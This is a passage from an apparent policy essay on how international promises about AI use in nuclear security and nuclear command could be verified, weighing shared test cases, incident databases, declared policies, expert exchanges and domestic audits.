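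Software is also easy to change. An operator can pass an inspection in the morning and lower the alarm threshold in the afternoon, and the gate will look the same. Inspectors can compute a digital fingerprint of a program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one they tested, but not that the gate is running it, that the settings are unchanged, or that a guard looks at the person's face before refusing entry. Unlike Ukraine, which had to remove its uranium only once, the operator has to keep such a promise on every shift.

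Secrecy makes both problems worse, because plants keep secret many of the settings an inspector would most need to see. In nuclear command, no government is likely to let a rival examine its software. The promise Biden and Xi made in 2024 concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, which may never be made, so there may never be a record to examine. A government could also keep people in charge in peacetime and switch to faster automated procedures in a crisis.

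Part of the difficulty, though, comes from vague wording, which negotiators can make more specific. The four-year goal was about physical material and still proved uncheckable. A commitment that "operators will use AI responsibly" is also too vague to check. An inspector could check a rule that "no door to a plutonium store opens without the approval of a named employee" by reading the access log and trying the door.

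### Partial remedies

**Shared test cases.** Regulators could agree on a set of staged intrusions and false passes, run them at home, and exchange only the error rates. Countries could then compare results without revealing a site's layout. Suppliers would soon train their products on any cases they had seen, so regulators would have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. A good result would apply only to the product version and conditions tested. For command systems, each government could test its own officers with simulated false warnings, but rivals would have to take its word for the outcome.

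**Incident reporting.** The IAEA's database on lost and stolen radioactive material shows that states will share some embarrassing information. A similar database for AI could record missed intruders, employees wrongly locked out and faults after an update, without naming the plant, though military forces would report far less than civilian operators. The descriptions would be more useful than the totals, because other operators could check their own systems for the same faults. The totals would be a poor measure of danger, because countries that look harder for incidents would report more of them.

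**Declared policies.** Governments can publish what they will not let AI do, as the General Assembly asked nuclear-weapon states to do in 2025. Secrecy need not prevent this. At the 2016 summit, the United States and Britain described in general terms how they protect military nuclear material, a highly secret subject. But according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, several countries would not sign even a modest joint statement about it. A declaration doesn't prove that a government follows it, but it gives a parliament, an auditor or an unhappy employee something to compare with what they see. This helps most in countries where they can speak safely.

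Officials could explain to foreign colleagues how they approve a software update, or what an officer must do when two sensors disagree. Cann and colleagues list a precedent, an expert exchange among the United States, Britain and France on protecting sites with large amounts of weapons-usable material. Leaders at the 2014 and 2016 summits also worked through scenarios together, an exercise Tobey considers highly successful despite early doubts. In a scenario about a false alarm from an AI system, participants would have to say who decides and how long that person has. Hosts would present their best procedures, and rivals would share less than allies.

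Domestic auditors can check more than any of these exchanges can, because they can have access that a foreigner would never get. Outsiders learned more from GAO's finding that countries met the guidelines in only half the visits than from most of the summits' progress reports, and GAO's summary named no sites. A forum could ask each member to have a cleared auditor examine its promises about AI and publish a short result. Governments without an independent auditor would be the hardest to persuade, even though their promises most need checking.
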